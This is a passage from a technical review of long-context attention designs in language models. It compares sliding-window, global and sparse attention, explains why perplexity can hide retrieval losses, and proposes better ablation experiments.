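LoGo has the best average in every column, by almost eight points at 64K. But alternating layers did about as well as the all-global control, which supports the defence of fixed patterns. GLM-9B, however, lost 19 points on RULER at 64K with the same 1:1 ratio and a much wider window, even after 190 billion tokens of further training.

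The averages do hide large differences between tasks. After the 32K stage, on texts of 32K tokens, the alternating model scored 64.0 on one single-needle task, where the control scored 83.0, and 53.0 on one multi-needle task, where the control scored 27.2. These scores come from single runs of small models, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is chance.

Pan and colleagues also varied the share of global layers in the fixed pattern. On 32K texts, the model scored 67.1 with a quarter of its layers global, 66.5 with half and 59.9 with three quarters. The scores fell as the share of global layers grew, but they should have risen if fixed patterns lost retrieval by restricting layers that the model needed. LoGo scored 73.2, 72.0 and 67.0 when the same shares of tokens used global attention, a lead of 5 to 7 points. At 16K its lead was less consistent, and it was 2.4 points behind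 with a quarter of tokens global.

Some of LoGo's lead may come from other parts of the design. Every layer contains both kinds of attention, with separate normalisation for each, and the model did not converge without this normalisation. A version that picks tokens at random would show how much the gate contributes, but the ablations don't include one. The gate's choices look sensible, though, because text that repeats a distant passage gets more global attention, while the later words of phrases such as "large language models" get less.

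Another design of this kind, *Switch Attention* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), starts from a trained all-global model with 1.5 billion parameters and adds a router to each of its 22 layers. For each token, the router picks either global attention or a window of 1,024 tokens. A penalty on global attention pushes the router towards the window, but the penalty is weaker when the next token is hard for the model to predict or when the two kinds of attention give very different outputs.

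After 8 billion tokens of further training at 32K, the model used global attention in about 13% of cases. It averaged 37.4 on tasks from LongBench, the same as the all-global model, while a fixed 3:1 pattern averaged 35.2. In a needle test, the routers used global attention about 30% of the time when the needle was outside the window and about 5% when it was inside, an adjustment that a fixed pattern can't make.

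However, neither design saves cache memory on its own. Any token might need global attention in any layer, so every layer has to keep the keys and values of the whole text. Both designs do save computation and reduce how much of the cache the model reads. At position 32K, Zhao and colleagues' model reads an average of 7,300 cached tokens per layer. A 3:1 pattern with the same window would read about 9,000 but store only 27% of an all-global cache. The layers that Tang and colleagues chose have the same drawback, because every layer becomes global again when their model generates its answer.

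LoGo can save memory if it replaces only the global layers of a fixed pattern. Pan and colleagues tried this with a 1:1 pattern, so that half the layers were local and the other half let half of the tokens attend globally. This combination averaged 65.6 on a set of recall tasks, compared with 65.1 for the plain 1:1 pattern and 64.7 for a 3:1 pattern. It keeps the smaller cache of the 1:1 pattern but loses most of LoGo's advantage over that pattern.

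### Selecting what to attend to

The GLM-5 team rejected windows altogether. They concluded that windows and recurrent layers leave an "inherent accuracy gap" on fine-grained retrieval, even when half the layers stay global. They put the gap at up to 5.69 points on RULER and 7.33 on RepoQA at 128K. But the RULER figure comes from the searched pattern and the RepoQA figure from SimpleGDN, and neither model did that well on both tests. The team measured the gap only in converted models.

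GLM-5 instead uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). In each layer, a small component called the indexer scores all earlier tokens for their relevance to the current one. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, even if they are 100,000 tokens back. In the first stage of training, the indexer learns to imitate the full attention weights while the rest of the model is frozen. In the second, both are trained together with the selection switched on. The GLM-5 team tested this on another model, GLM-4.7-Flash. After the first stage alone, its RULER score at 128K fell from 79.21 to 71.35. After joint training on 150 billion tokens, its score was 0.35 points below the original at 128K, and 0.5 to 1.7 points above it at 16K, 32K and 64K.

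This loss is much smaller than GLM-9B's with the searched pattern, though the two tests used different models. The team's description of DSA as "lossless by construction" is too strong, because if a relevant token misses the top 2,048, the layer ignores it for the current position, although later tokens can still select it. When the team converted GLM-5 itself, the score at 128K rose from 79.7 to 86.0 on SQuAD, a question-answering test, but fell from 66.3 to 63.0 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages.

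DSA also still requires some of the computation of global attention, because its indexer compares each token with all earlier ones in every layer. *IndexCache* (2026) notes that this becomes a significant share of the attention computation in long texts. GLM-5.2, a later version, uses one indexer for every four layers. According to the project page *GLM 5*, this cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context of one million tokens.

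The cache still has to hold every earlier token in every layer, because any of them might be selected later. GLM-5 saves memory by compressing what it stores for each token. Each layer keeps 576 numbers per token, compared with 2,048 in the team's baseline, which has eight KV heads. Excluding what the indexer stores, that is 28% of the baseline, about the same share as a 3:1 pattern with W = 1024 needs at 32K tokens.

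## Whether perplexity shows what is lost

The main evidence that a few global layers are enough is perplexity, which hardly changed when Google DeepMind made more layers local or narrowed their windows. On tests such as RULER, however, some models with fixed patterns lost most of their score, which suggests that these patterns hurt retrieval. Both sets of results can be right because perplexity averages over every token in a text. A model could get much worse at predicting a few tokens without changing the average much.

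### How an average hides a failure

Suppose a long report names a contractor on page 2 and again on page 60. Only the few tokens of the name on page 60 depend on page 2. The words around them follow from grammar and the subject of the paragraph, so a model that can no longer use page 2 would predict nearly all of page 60 as well as before.

Tokens near the start of a text dilute the effect further, because the window removes nothing from their context. Qiao and colleagues measured ordinary loss on web texts with a median length of 269 tokens. In more than half of these texts, a local layer with W = 512 can attend to everything that a global layer can.

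Gemma 2 gives a worked example. When Google DeepMind narrowed the trained 9B model's windows from 4,096 to 1,024 tokens, the reported figure rose from 1.63 to 1.64. If these are perplexities, the loss is their natural logarithm, measured in nats, and it rose by

ln(1.64) − ln(1.63) ≈ 0.006 nats per token

Both figures are rounded, so the true rise could be anything from 0 to 0.012. If the rise of 0.006 nats were spread evenly, a correct token that used to get a probability of 50% would now get 49.7%, which makes no practical difference. But the average would rise by the same amount if the loss rose by a full nat on 0.6% of tokens and stayed the same on the rest. A rise of one nat makes the probability of the correct token 2.7 times lower, so 50% would fall to 18%.

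If the figures are losses mislabelled as perplexity, the average loss rises by 0.01 nats per token, or between 0 and 0.02 allowing for rounding. A rise of 0.01 could come from a tiny increase on every token or from an increase of a full nat on one token in a hundred.

Tokens that depend heavily on distant text are about that rare. In a set of government reports averaging 13,317 tokens, Qiao and colleagues counted 78 such tokens per report, or 0.6%. By their definition, each of these tokens is at least 2 nats easier to predict from the whole text than from a short excerpt. If a model lost all of that benefit and nothing else changed, its average loss would rise by at least 0.012 nats. On the second reading of the Gemma 2 figures, this is enough to turn 1.63 into 1.64.

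Such a complete failure is unlikely in Gemma 2, where half the layers stayed global. Gemma 2's validation texts may also contain a different share of these tokens. But its perplexity figures can't rule out such a failure. Gemma 3's ratio plot can't rule one out in that model either, since a change of 0.1 in perplexity on the plot may be as little as 0.004 nats.

*A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports a real failure of this kind in its comparison of ways to extend the 4K context of Llama 2 7B. One method, LM-Infinite, gives every layer a sliding window plus the first few tokens of the text, without retraining. Between 4K and 8K tokens, its perplexity on books improved slightly, from 6.30 to 6.25, while its RULER score fell from 81.1 to 30.0. At 8K, an all-global version fine-tuned on longer texts scored 77.8 on RULER,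 48 points higher than LM-Infinite, although its perplexity of 6.09 was only 0.026 nats lower in loss.

### Measuring only the tokens that need distant text

Researchers had suspected the problem for some time. *Giraffe* (2023), another study of context extension, found that perplexity was less sensitive than a line-retrieval test to declining use of the context, and that the two measures ranked the models differently. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* suggested that perplexity may reflect only how well a model handles local information.

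Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, traced the problem to individual tokens. They began with LongEval, where a model has to return the number stored on a named line of a long list. Most of the expected answer is standard wording that any model can predict from the question, and only the number requires the list. They measured perplexity separately on the number and on the standard wording.

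| Model and prompt length | Accuracy | Perplexity, number | Perplexity, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, 2K | 100 | 1.49 | 2.15 |
| Yi-6B, 28K | 48 | 2.08 | 2.24 |
| CLEX-7B, 2K | 82 | 1.31 | 2.22 |
| CLEX-7B, 28K | 24 | 2.59 | 2.24 |

Accuracy falls by more than half in both models, and perplexity on the number rises with it. On the other tokens it barely changes.

Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues used a strong model to find the tokens that depend on distant text. For each token x(i), this evaluator computes

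gain(i) = log P(x(i) | all earlier tokens) − log P(x(i) | last K tokens)

with K = 4096. A token counts as a key token if its gain is above 2 and its log probability given the whole text is above −2. In other words, the whole text must make the token at least 7.4 times as likely, and must raise its probability to at least 13.5%. The second condition removes tokens that remain hard to predict either way. On LongEval, where the right tokens are known, the gain alone separated answers from other tokens with 85.6% accuracy, and both conditions together reached 98.2%.

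LongPPL, which Qiao and colleagues later used, is perplexity computed only on the key tokens. Using Qwen2-72B as the evaluator, Fang and colleagues calculated it for nine released models on 50 government reports and compared it with benchmark scores. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so a good measure has a correlation with those scores close to −1.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
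|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

A smaller evaluator, Llama-3.1-8B, gave equally strong correlations. But with only nine models, the 95% intervals for the correlation with RULER are wide, running from about −0.4 to 0.8 for ordinary perplexity and from −0.97 to −0.4 for LongPPL. The comparison also puts ordinary perplexity at a disadvantage, because the nine models come from different developers and don't all divide text into the same tokens, which makes their perplexities per token hard to compare. Perplexity should work better in an ablation, where the models share a tokeniser and training data.

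LongPPL also depends on how it selects tokens. Without the second condition, it hardly correlated with the benchmarks. When each model chose its own key tokens, eight of the nine scored between 1.64 and 1.75, too close to tell good models from bad ones.

A training experiment gives better evidence that these tokens matter. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned models on long texts, giving extra weight to tokens that gained from distant context. After 200 steps, Llama 2 7B scored 0.7 to 7.0 points higher on RULER than with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, depending on the setting. The gain was 10.2 points for Llama 2 13B and 0.6 for Mistral 7B. They ran six short-text benchmarks in only one setting, and the average score there was the same with both methods.

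### Later tests and objections

One of Qiao and colleagues' LongPPL comparisons bears directly on Gemma 3's ratio plot. With W = 128, models with local-to-global ratios of 1:1 and 3:1 had almost the same ordinary loss. On LongPPL, the 3:1 models were worse at small sizes, although the gap closed as the models grew. The ratio can therefore have an effect that ordinary loss doesn't show. Part of the contrast may come from the texts, though, since ordinary loss was measured on short web texts and LongPPL on long reports.

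They also removed position encoding from the global layers of their W = 128 models. Ordinary loss and scores on short benchmarks hardly changed, but RULER scores at 16K rose by 9.5 points in the 0.22B model and 6.8 in the 0.66B model. Ordinary loss and LongPPL can also rank models differently. In the smallest model with recurrent layers, adding a short convolution (a fixed-width mixing of neighbouring tokens) lowered ordinary loss by 0.013 nats after the longest training run but raised LongPPL by 3%.

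Lu and colleagues defend perplexity, arguing that earlier studies found no link between it and long-context scores because those studies compared models with different origins and training data. They compared ten variants of Llama 2 7B and used the same data for all the fine-tuned ones. Variants with lower perplexity at 32K generally had higher RULER scores, with a rank correlation above 0.8 across all ten. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites both this result and LongPPL as restoring perplexity's standing as a measure of long-context ability.

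But that correlation depends on large differences in perplexity, which ranged from 5.79 to 14.52. The five variants fine-tuned with exact attention had perplexities within about 3% of each other, and among them the rank correlation was close to zero. Two of these, position interpolation and YaRN, had nearly the same perplexity but scored 57.7 and 37.0 on RULER. Changing the ratio or the window usually changes perplexity by about 1% or less, which is within the range where perplexity did not predict the ranking.

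Another objection is that distant text helps many tokens, not just a few. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) doubled the context of three long-context models, from various starting lengths, and found that in almost all settings more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict, while a smaller share became harder. Average loss therefore reflects a benefit spread over many tokens. This makes it more plausible that a small rise in loss is harmless, since many tokens may each have become slightly harder to predict, but it doesn't show whether a few became much harder.

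Ordinary perplexity is a better measure than LongPPL for some purposes. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared ways of writing out reasoning with Gemma 3 4B. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, while two versions of LongPPL reached 0.60 and 0.62. The texts were short, so there was little distant context for LongPPL to correct for.

### Perplexity beside long-context scores

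The Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 ablations report no long-context tests, so they can't show whether perplexity agrees with such tests. The table covers experiments that report both. The MiMo figures come from Xiaomi, and the SWAX figures come from *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization*. Changes are in points unless marked as percentages, and lower perplexity is better.

| Change | Perplexity or general score | Long-context tests |
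|---|---|---|
| MiMo ablation, 32B: all-global to W = 128 | seven general tests +1.6 | RULER 0.0, NoLiMa +1.5, MRCR +1.9 |
| MiMo ablation, 32B: W = 128 to 512 | seven general tests −0.5 | RULER −4.7, NoLiMa −12.7, MRCR −14.8 |
| SWAX, 1.4B: W = 128 to 2048 | perplexity −1.1%, short benchmarks +1.1 | needle tasks −16, LongBench +0.5, BABILong +2.6 |
| SWAX, 7B: W = 128 to 2048 | perplexity −0.3%, short benchmarks +0.5 | needle tasks −5.3 |
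| Qiao and colleagues, 0.22B: all-global to W = 128 | 19 short benchmarks −0.1 | RULER at 16K +10.2 |
| Qiao and colleagues, 0.66B: all-global to W = 128 | 19 short benchmarks +0.9 | RULER at 16K −1.0 |
| GLM-9B: all-global to strict alternation, no further training | RULER at 4K −0.3 | RULER at 64K −77.0 |
| Lu and colleagues, 7B at 8K: all-global to windows in every layer | perplexity +2.6% | RULER −47.7 |

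The perplexity and general scores in the middle column predict the results in the right-hand column poorly. Choosing SWAX's window by perplexity would have meant picking the model that is worse at retrieval, at both sizes. The GLM row has no perplexity or general score, so it instead uses RULER at 4K, a length that the window covers.

In the table's first row and its 0.66B row, general scores rose slightly and retrieval hardly changed, so the table doesn't show that perplexity always hides a loss. Because perplexity can stay flat whether or not retrieval gets worse, Gemma 3's small perplexity changes are weak evidence about retrieval either way.

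### What the long-context tests detect

The tests in the right-hand column give inconsistent results for the same model. When Xiaomi widened the window to 512, scores on NoLiMa and MRCR fell about three times as far as those on RULER. Xiaomi ran RULER and NoLiMa on the base models but MRCR after fine-tuning on long texts, and its NoLiMa test was an in-house version with worked examples in the prompt. The tests also make different demands on a model.

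A plain needle test is the easiest because the question usually repeats words from the hidden fact and the filler contains nothing similar, so a model can find the fact by matching words and then copy it. In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models. Almost all had near-perfect scores on plain needle tests, but only half still performed adequately on RULER's 13 tasks at 32K tokens.

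Hsieh and colleagues found failures in Yi-34B that the plain test does not detect. When they replaced the filler with other needles of the same form, accuracy at 256K tokens fell by about 40 points. Asking for eight needles instead of one lowered accuracy by about 15 points. When the task was to find the most common words in a list, more than 80% of the model's output at 128K was copied from the worked example in the prompt. The model also made more errors in tracking variables as the chains of assignments grew longer.

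However, eight of RULER's 13 tasks are still needle tasks, and most results report only the average. A 40-point fall on one task lowers that average by only about 3 points, so it can hide a loss as perplexity does, though to a lesser extent. Hsieh and colleagues list other limitations, including that RULER does not score each depth in the text separately and has not been shown to predict performance in real use.

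In NoLiMa, the model can't find the answer just by matching words. For example, the text might say that Marta rents a room beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who lives in Paris. The model has to connect the tower with the city to find the right sentence. In MRCR, the similar items all match the question equally well, and only their order identifies the right one.

By 2026 the plain needle test is saturated. Xiaomi reports success rates of nearly 100% for MiMo-V2-Flash from 32K to 256K tokens. RULER is nearly saturated for strong models. Gemini 1.5 Pro already scored 94.4 at 128K in Hsieh and colleagues' tests. Gemma 4 31B scores slightly higher, but it is still far from saturating eight-needle MRCR.

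Saturation depends on the model as well as the test. RULER still separates the small models that Qiao and colleagues tested, which score between 25 and 53 at 16K. Harder tests can be uninformative for small models because their scores are already very low. The SWAX models' scores on BABILong, for example, are too low to fall much further.

### What would be enough

Perplexity remains useful partly because it takes little compute. Fang and colleagues computed it for Mistral 7B in 2.8 seconds per long document, while *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (2025) estimates that one full RULER run at 32K takes about 9 GPU hours. Perplexity also changes smoothly with training, even in models too small to answer retrieval questions. Qiao and colleagues fitted curves to the loss of their smaller models and used them to predict the loss of larger ones. They found LongPPL noisier,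 particularly early in training, and had to drop reports with fewer than ten key tokens because the results sometimes jumped to extreme values.

Perplexity is a good way to compare many small training runs and discard designs that harm ordinary prediction. A large rise is a clear warning, but a small rise needs to be broken down by token to show what was lost.

Plotting loss against position in the text is a simple first step. Lu and colleagues did this and found that the loss of their long-context models differed from that of a version of Llama 2 limited to 4K chunks only after the first 4K tokens. Plotting by position keeps early tokens from diluting the difference, but the loss at each position still averages over many tokens that don't need distant text.

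A better breakdown would sort tokens by the distance to the earlier text they depend on. A strong all-global model could predict each token from the last 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, and from the whole text. Each token would go into the band where the added context improves its prediction most. The team would then report each ablation model's loss for every band. LongPPL with K = 4096 has only one boundary, so it leaves out a token that depends on a word 1,000 positions back, although windows of 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens differ at that distance. If two designs differed only in the bands beyond the narrower window, the window would probably be the cause, whereas a difference in every band might simply mean that one training run went worse.

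The bands need a lot of text because the tokens that matter are rare. Qiao and colleagues' 8,898 usable reports provide plenty, with nearly 700,000 key tokens.

Loss by distance would still not show whether a model can answer a question about the text, so the team also needs several retrieval tasks, reported separately. These should include multiple needles, variable tracing, a test where the question shares no words with the passage that answers it, and a test that depends on order. The texts should be long enough that the all-global control scores well below 100, but short enough that it still scores far above chance.

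Finally, each design needs several training runs with different random seeds, to show how much scores vary when the design stays the same. More test questions can't replace these runs, because they reduce only the error from sampling questions. With 500 questions for each of 13 tasks, that standard error is already at most about 0.6 points for a RULER average, far less than many of the differences in the table.

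None of the experiments in the table meets all these conditions. Repeated training runs are expensive for large models, but measuring loss by distance requires no new training. Google DeepMind could do this for the models behind Gemma 3's ratio plot, if it still has them.

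## Whether training and layer placement explain the conflict

A model that Xiaomi trained from scratch with W = 128 matched its all-global control on RULER. When the GLM-5 team made every second layer of GLM-9B local, the model lost 77 points at 64K. A different benchmark could hardly account for a difference that large. But the two experiments differed in much more than their ratios and windows, and several other experiments have set-ups that fall between them.

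In one of these, a systematic study of mixed designs titled *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch, using W = 512 at several ratios. Their local layers could also attend to the first 64 tokens, which function much like a sink bias.

### The set-ups side by side

The table lists experiments comparing a mixed design with an all-global model on long texts. The last two rows are conversions of trained models, and the rest are models trained from scratch. A dash marks an unclear detail.

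| Experiment | Size | Training tokens | Training length | Ratio, W | Sinks | Global layers | Change from all-global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 32B | 290B | 8K, 32K | –, 128 | bias | – | RULER at 32K: 0.0 |
| Qiao and colleagues | 0.22B, 0.66B | 100B | 16K | 1:1, 128 | bias | every second | RULER at 16K: +10.2, −1.0 |
| Pan and colleagues | 1.5B | 120B | 8K, 32K, 128K | 1:1, 128 | – | every second | needles at 64K: +2.1 |
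| Liu and colleagues | 0.4B to 1B | 50B | 4K | 3:1, 128 | none | every fourth | RULER: higher (plots only) |
| Wang and colleagues | 3B | 400B or 2T | 4K | 3:1, 2048 | none described | – | RULER at 4K: −6.9 |
| Bae and colleagues | 1B | 71B | 8K | 4.3:1, 512 | 64 tokens | spread out | needles: poor outside the window |
| GLM-9B | 9B | 0, then 190B | 64K | 1:1, 4096 | – | every second | RULER at 64K: −77.0, then −19.4 |
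| Tang and colleagues | 4B | 0 | – | 3:1, 2048 | 10 tokens | every fourth | LongMemEval: −18.8 |

The studies also differ in position encoding. Liu and colleagues leave it out of the global layers. Bae and colleagues use rotary encoding throughout, with a base frequency of 500,000 in the global layers and 10,000 in the local ones. Qiao and colleagues tried global layers with and without it.

### Which results contradict each other

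Xiaomi's result and GLM-9B's don't conflict, because only GLM-9B had learned to retrieve with global attention in every layer. Conversion easily explains the immediate collapse. It less obviously explains why 19 points were still missing after training on 190 billion more tokens, which is more than Pan and colleagues used to train their smaller models from scratch.

The window may be part of the reason. Because GLM-9B's local layers used W = 4096, the extra training may have put little pressure on its remaining global layers to take over retrieval, as in Qiao and colleagues' wide-window models. Nobody has repeated the GLM-9B experiment with a narrow window, so this is a guess.

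Training from scratch doesn't always prevent a loss either. Wang and colleagues' 3B model with W = 2048 still fell behind its control on RULER at 4K. Training length is a likely factor here. In a sequence of T tokens, the share of query-key pairs that only a global layer can use is about

(1 − W/T)²

With a window of W = 2048 and a sequence length of T = 4096, about 25% of the query-key pairs in causal attention lie outside the window. In Xiaomi's first training stage, with W = 128 and T = 8192, the share was 97%. Wang and colleagues' global layers therefore had far fewer chances to learn something that the local layers could not do.

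Bae and colleagues and Pan and colleagues come closest to really contradicting each other. Both teams trained from scratch with fixed patterns, initially on 8K sequences, and used about 70 tokens per parameter before testing (counting Pan and colleagues' 32K stage). Yet Bae and colleagues' model did poorly at finding needles outside its window, while Pan and colleagues' models did as well as their control, even when only a quarter of the layers were global.

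The most obvious remaining difference is the window, which is 512 tokens in one case and 128 in the other. If a model with W = 512 learns to retrieve later than one with W = 128, as may have happened in Xiaomi's experiment, 70 tokens per parameter could still have been too few. But Bae and colleagues trained no model with W = 128, and Pan and colleagues also included a stage of training on longer texts, which could have helped.

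A shortage of global layers is a weaker explanation. Bae and colleagues' sliding-window model had three global layers out of 16. They also trained a model with two global layers and eleven recurrent (Mamba) layers, and it found needles in texts up to about 1.5 times the training length. Two global layers are evidently enough for a model to learn this task, at least alongside recurrent layers.

Their fine-tuning results are harder to interpret because the scores probably vary a good deal between runs. On GovReport, a test of summarising long reports, the sliding-window model scored 18.9 and the all-global model 20.6. The windows could have caused that gap. But the sliding-window model also scored 6.2 points lower on SQuAD, and lost context can't explain much of that drop because SQuAD's passages are single paragraphs that mostly fit inside a 512-token window.

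Training length also affects the gap in ordinary loss. At 8K, with 60 billion tokens each, the mixed model's loss was 0.009 nats lower than the all-global model's. The gap was 0.031 nats at 16K and 0.069 at 32K. Bae and colleagues matched compute rather than tokens in those two runs, so the mixed model saw 12% more tokens at 16K and 3% more at 32K. But the gap was larger at 32K, where the token counts were nearly equal. A team that trained only at 8K would have found a much smaller benefit from local layers than one that trained at 32K.

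### Moving the global layers

In converted models, the choice of global layers matters a great deal. It made a difference of 10 points on LongMemEval in Tang and colleagues' tests, and of 18 points on RULER at 64K for GLM-9B, even after further training. Bae and colleagues tested whether it also matters in models trained from scratch, using 16-layer models trained on 60 billion tokens each. The table gives the loss on held-out web text and on books, and the average accuracy on five short benchmarks.

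| Ratio | Global layers | Loss, web | Loss, books | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-global | all 16 | 2.750 | 2.875 | 52.0 |
| 1:1, front | 1, 3, … 15 | 2.745 | 2.865 | 52.3 |
| 1:1, end | 2, 4, … 16 | 2.743 | 2.868 | 52.9 |
| 3:1, front | 1, 4, 7, 10 | 2.742 | 2.867 | 52.9 |
| 3:1, middle | 4, 7, 10, 13 | 2.740 | 2.862 | 52.7 |
| 3:1, end | 4, 7, 10, 16 | 2.742 | 2.867 | 52.9 |
| 4.3:1, front | 1, 9, 13 | 2.742 | 2.868 | 52.1 |
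| 4.3:1, middle | 5, 9, 13 | 2.741 | 2.867 | 52.7 |
| 4.3:1, end | 5, 9, 16 | 2.741 | 2.868 | 52.9 |

Bae and colleagues write the last ratio as 1:5, with the number of global layers first. They conclude that spreading the global layers through the middle of the model works best, but their results support this only weakly. The middle placement has the lowest loss, but by at most 0.002 on web text and 0.005 on books, and the end placement has the highest or joint highest accuracy at every ratio. With one run per design, differences this small could be due to chance.

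The placements also hardly differ. At the two higher ratios, the front and end versions each differ from the middle version in the position of only one global layer. No model had all its global layers at the bottom or at the top, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of a very lopsided placement.

The benchmarks are a bigger limitation. Bae and colleagues also trained a model with no global layers, using the same compute as the all-global control but more tokens, since each token took less compute. It averaged 54.9 on the same five benchmarks, 2.9 points above the control. If a model can do this well without global layers, these benchmarks are unlikely to show where global layers should go.

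Placement mattered when the other layers were Mamba layers. With a single attention layer, loss was lowest when that layer was in the middle and clearly worse when it came first. Bae and colleagues found that attention in early layers spreads almost evenly over all tokens, and they suspect that this conflicts with Mamba's focus on nearby text. The sliding-window models show no comparable increase in loss, so on this evidence Xiaomi's choice of a global first layer for MiMo looks harmless.

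The results on placement don't conflict, because Tang et al. and the GLM-5 team measured retrieval in converted models, while Bae et al. measured loss and short benchmarks in models trained from scratch. Placement could still affect retrieval in a model trained from scratch.

### The same window in two implementations

Results can depend on the code even when the ratio, window and training are the same. In *Sliding Window Recurrences for Sequence Models*, Secrieru, Brixi and colleagues (2025) developed a recurrent layer meant to replace local attention, and trained sliding-window models for comparison. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters and 16 layers, and was trained on 100 billion tokens in 8K-token sequences.

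| Model | Ratio | Perplexity | Thousand tokens per second, per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-global | – | 10.95 | 49.4 |
| W = 2048 | 1:1 | 10.94 | 55.9 |
| W = 128 | 1:1 | 16.07 | 60.4 |
| W = 128, sinks and scaling | 1:1 | 10.90 | 51.2 |
| W = 128, sinks and scaling | 3:1 | 10.91 | 55.2 |

The narrow window raises perplexity by 5.12 without sinks and scaling, but with them it does slightly better than the control, even at 3:1. Secrieru and colleagues don't report sinks and scaling separately, so we can't tell from the table which one made the difference. They also note that the choice of software for sliding-window attention significantly affects both speed and loss.

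A rise in perplexity from 10.95 to 16.07 is 0.38 nats per token, which is very large for a model that keeps half its layers global. Bae and colleagues' model with no global layers came within 0.01 nats of its all-global control on web text, although it had wider windows and sink tokens. Xiaomi's W = 128 model without a sink bias lost only a few points on general benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also used W = 128, apparently without sinks, since they list sink bias as future work. Their mixed models had lower training loss than an all-global model with rotary encoding.

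The 5.12-point drop therefore probably came from something that went wrong in that particular implementation at narrow widths, which adding sinks and scaling fixed or avoided. A 128-token window probably doesn't cause a drop that large by itself, even without sinks.

If Secrieru and colleagues had stopped at their first version, their ablation would have seemed to show clearly that W = 2048 was harmless and W = 128 ruined the model. The second version reverses the order, though the remaining difference of 0.04 is too small to mean much. When a paper tests only one implementation, readers can't separate the effect of the window from the effect of the code. This applies to good results too, since a flaw in the control would make local layers look better than they are.

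Speed also depends on the implementation. With sinks, the 1:1 model with W = 128 trained only 4% faster than the all-global model and more slowly than the model with W = 2048, although it computes far fewer query-key pairs than either.

A team can easily find some of these problems by running a few sequences through both its sliding-window code and ordinary attention with a window mask, then checking that the outputs agree. This would catch a coding error, but not a correctly implemented design that trains badly.

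### Removing position encoding from the global layers

Qiao and colleagues' models with W = 128 scored higher on RULER when their global layers had no position encoding, which changes the apparent effect of the local layers. The table gives the difference in RULER score between each version of the 1:1 model and an all-global control with rotary encoding.

| Model and context | Rotary in every layer | Rotary in local layers only |
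|---|---|---|
| 0.22B at 16K | +10.2 | +19.7 |
| 0.66B at 16K | −1.0 | +5.7 |
| 0.66B at 32K | −2.0 | +3.1 |

At 0.66 billion parameters, the same local-to-global ratio and window width look slightly harmful with one position encoding and clearly helpful with the other.

The comparison lacks an all-global model with rotary encoding in only half its layers, so the last column mixes the effect of the windows with that of the encoding. Liu and colleagues trained all-global models with rotary encoding in only some layers, and these had lower loss and better long-context scores than models with rotary encoding throughout. Part of the gain in the last column is therefore probably not due to the windows.

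Liu and colleagues also ran these all-global models on texts longer than the 4K tokens they were trained on. They limited the layers with rotary encoding to the most recent 4K tokens, and in the other layers they scaled up the attention scores as the text grew, to keep attention from spreading too thinly. The models then did about as well as mixed models trained with W = 128. A window therefore helps on texts beyond the training length partly because it keeps the rotary layers from attending over distances that did not occur in training. This benefit should shrink once a model has trained on long texts, so a test at four times the training length can favour local layers more than a test within that length.

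The best ratio may also depend on the position encoding. With rotary encoding everywhere, Qiao and colleagues found that small models did worse on LongPPL at 3:1 than at 1:1. Liu and colleagues used only global heads and mixed those with and without rotary encoding in each layer. In most cases, they got the best results when only a quarter of the heads lacked it. A larger share made the models worse on texts longer than the training length.

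The benefit also varies by task. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) compared models that use rotary encoding throughout with models that use it only in the local layers. The local-only models did better at question answering and at retrieving several targets, but worse at telling competing keys apart. The paper traced this to weaker information about position, using a controlled pretraining experiment. The best encoding for MRCR, which depends on order, might therefore differ from the one that gives the best RULER average.

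### A grid that would separate the causes

To separate these causes, a team would have to vary them together. It could train 24-layer models from scratch at ratios of 1:1, 3:1 and 5:1, with windows of 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens. For each combination, it would try the global layers at the bottom, spread evenly through the model, and at the top. Comparing these three placements is a much stronger test of placement than moving one layer. Training each design with and without a sink bias gives 54 models. Two all-global controls, one with the bias and one without, bring the total to 56, or 168 with three random seeds each.

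The whole grid would take roughly as much compute as Xiaomi used to pretrain its four models with 32 billion parameters. Bae and colleagues' all-global model with 1 billion parameters took 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations for 60 billion tokens. At that rate, with 200 billion tokens per model, the grid would take about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. Xiaomi's models took about 2.2 × 10²³ by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, if every parameter was active for every token.

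The team should test each model at several points in training, for example after 10, 60 and 200 tokens per parameter. If models with W = 512 start behind those with W = 128 and then catch up, the amount of training would explain why Xiaomi disagrees with Qiao and colleagues about that width. Testing position encoding would need only a few extra runs, which should include an all-global model that leaves out rotary encoding in the same layers as the mixed model it is compared with.

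Finally, the team could convert its all-global controls to each layout and train them further. If a converted model loses retrieval ability but a model trained from scratch in the same layout has it, the conversion caused the loss. If neither model has it, the layout is the cause.

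## What the scores imply about the path information takes

Even a complete grid would show only which designs can retrieve distant facts, and the four views also differ on how models do it. If stacked windows are enough, facts can travel through the local layers one window at a time. If a few global layers handle long-range retrieval, their heads retrieve the facts. If fixed patterns lose retrieval, only particular layers can retrieve them. The route matters for design because a narrower window limits any step in the local layers but does not affect a global head that reads the fact directly.

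A benchmark score measures only whether the answer was right, and information can take several paths through the network to produce the same answer. The attention masks rule out some of these paths.

### How far the local layers reach on their own

Each local layer extends a relay by at most W − 1 tokens. If the global layers moved nothing, the whole model could therefore carry a fact no further than

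reach = number of local layers × (W − 1)

DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, derive the same limit and stress that it describes only possible dependence.

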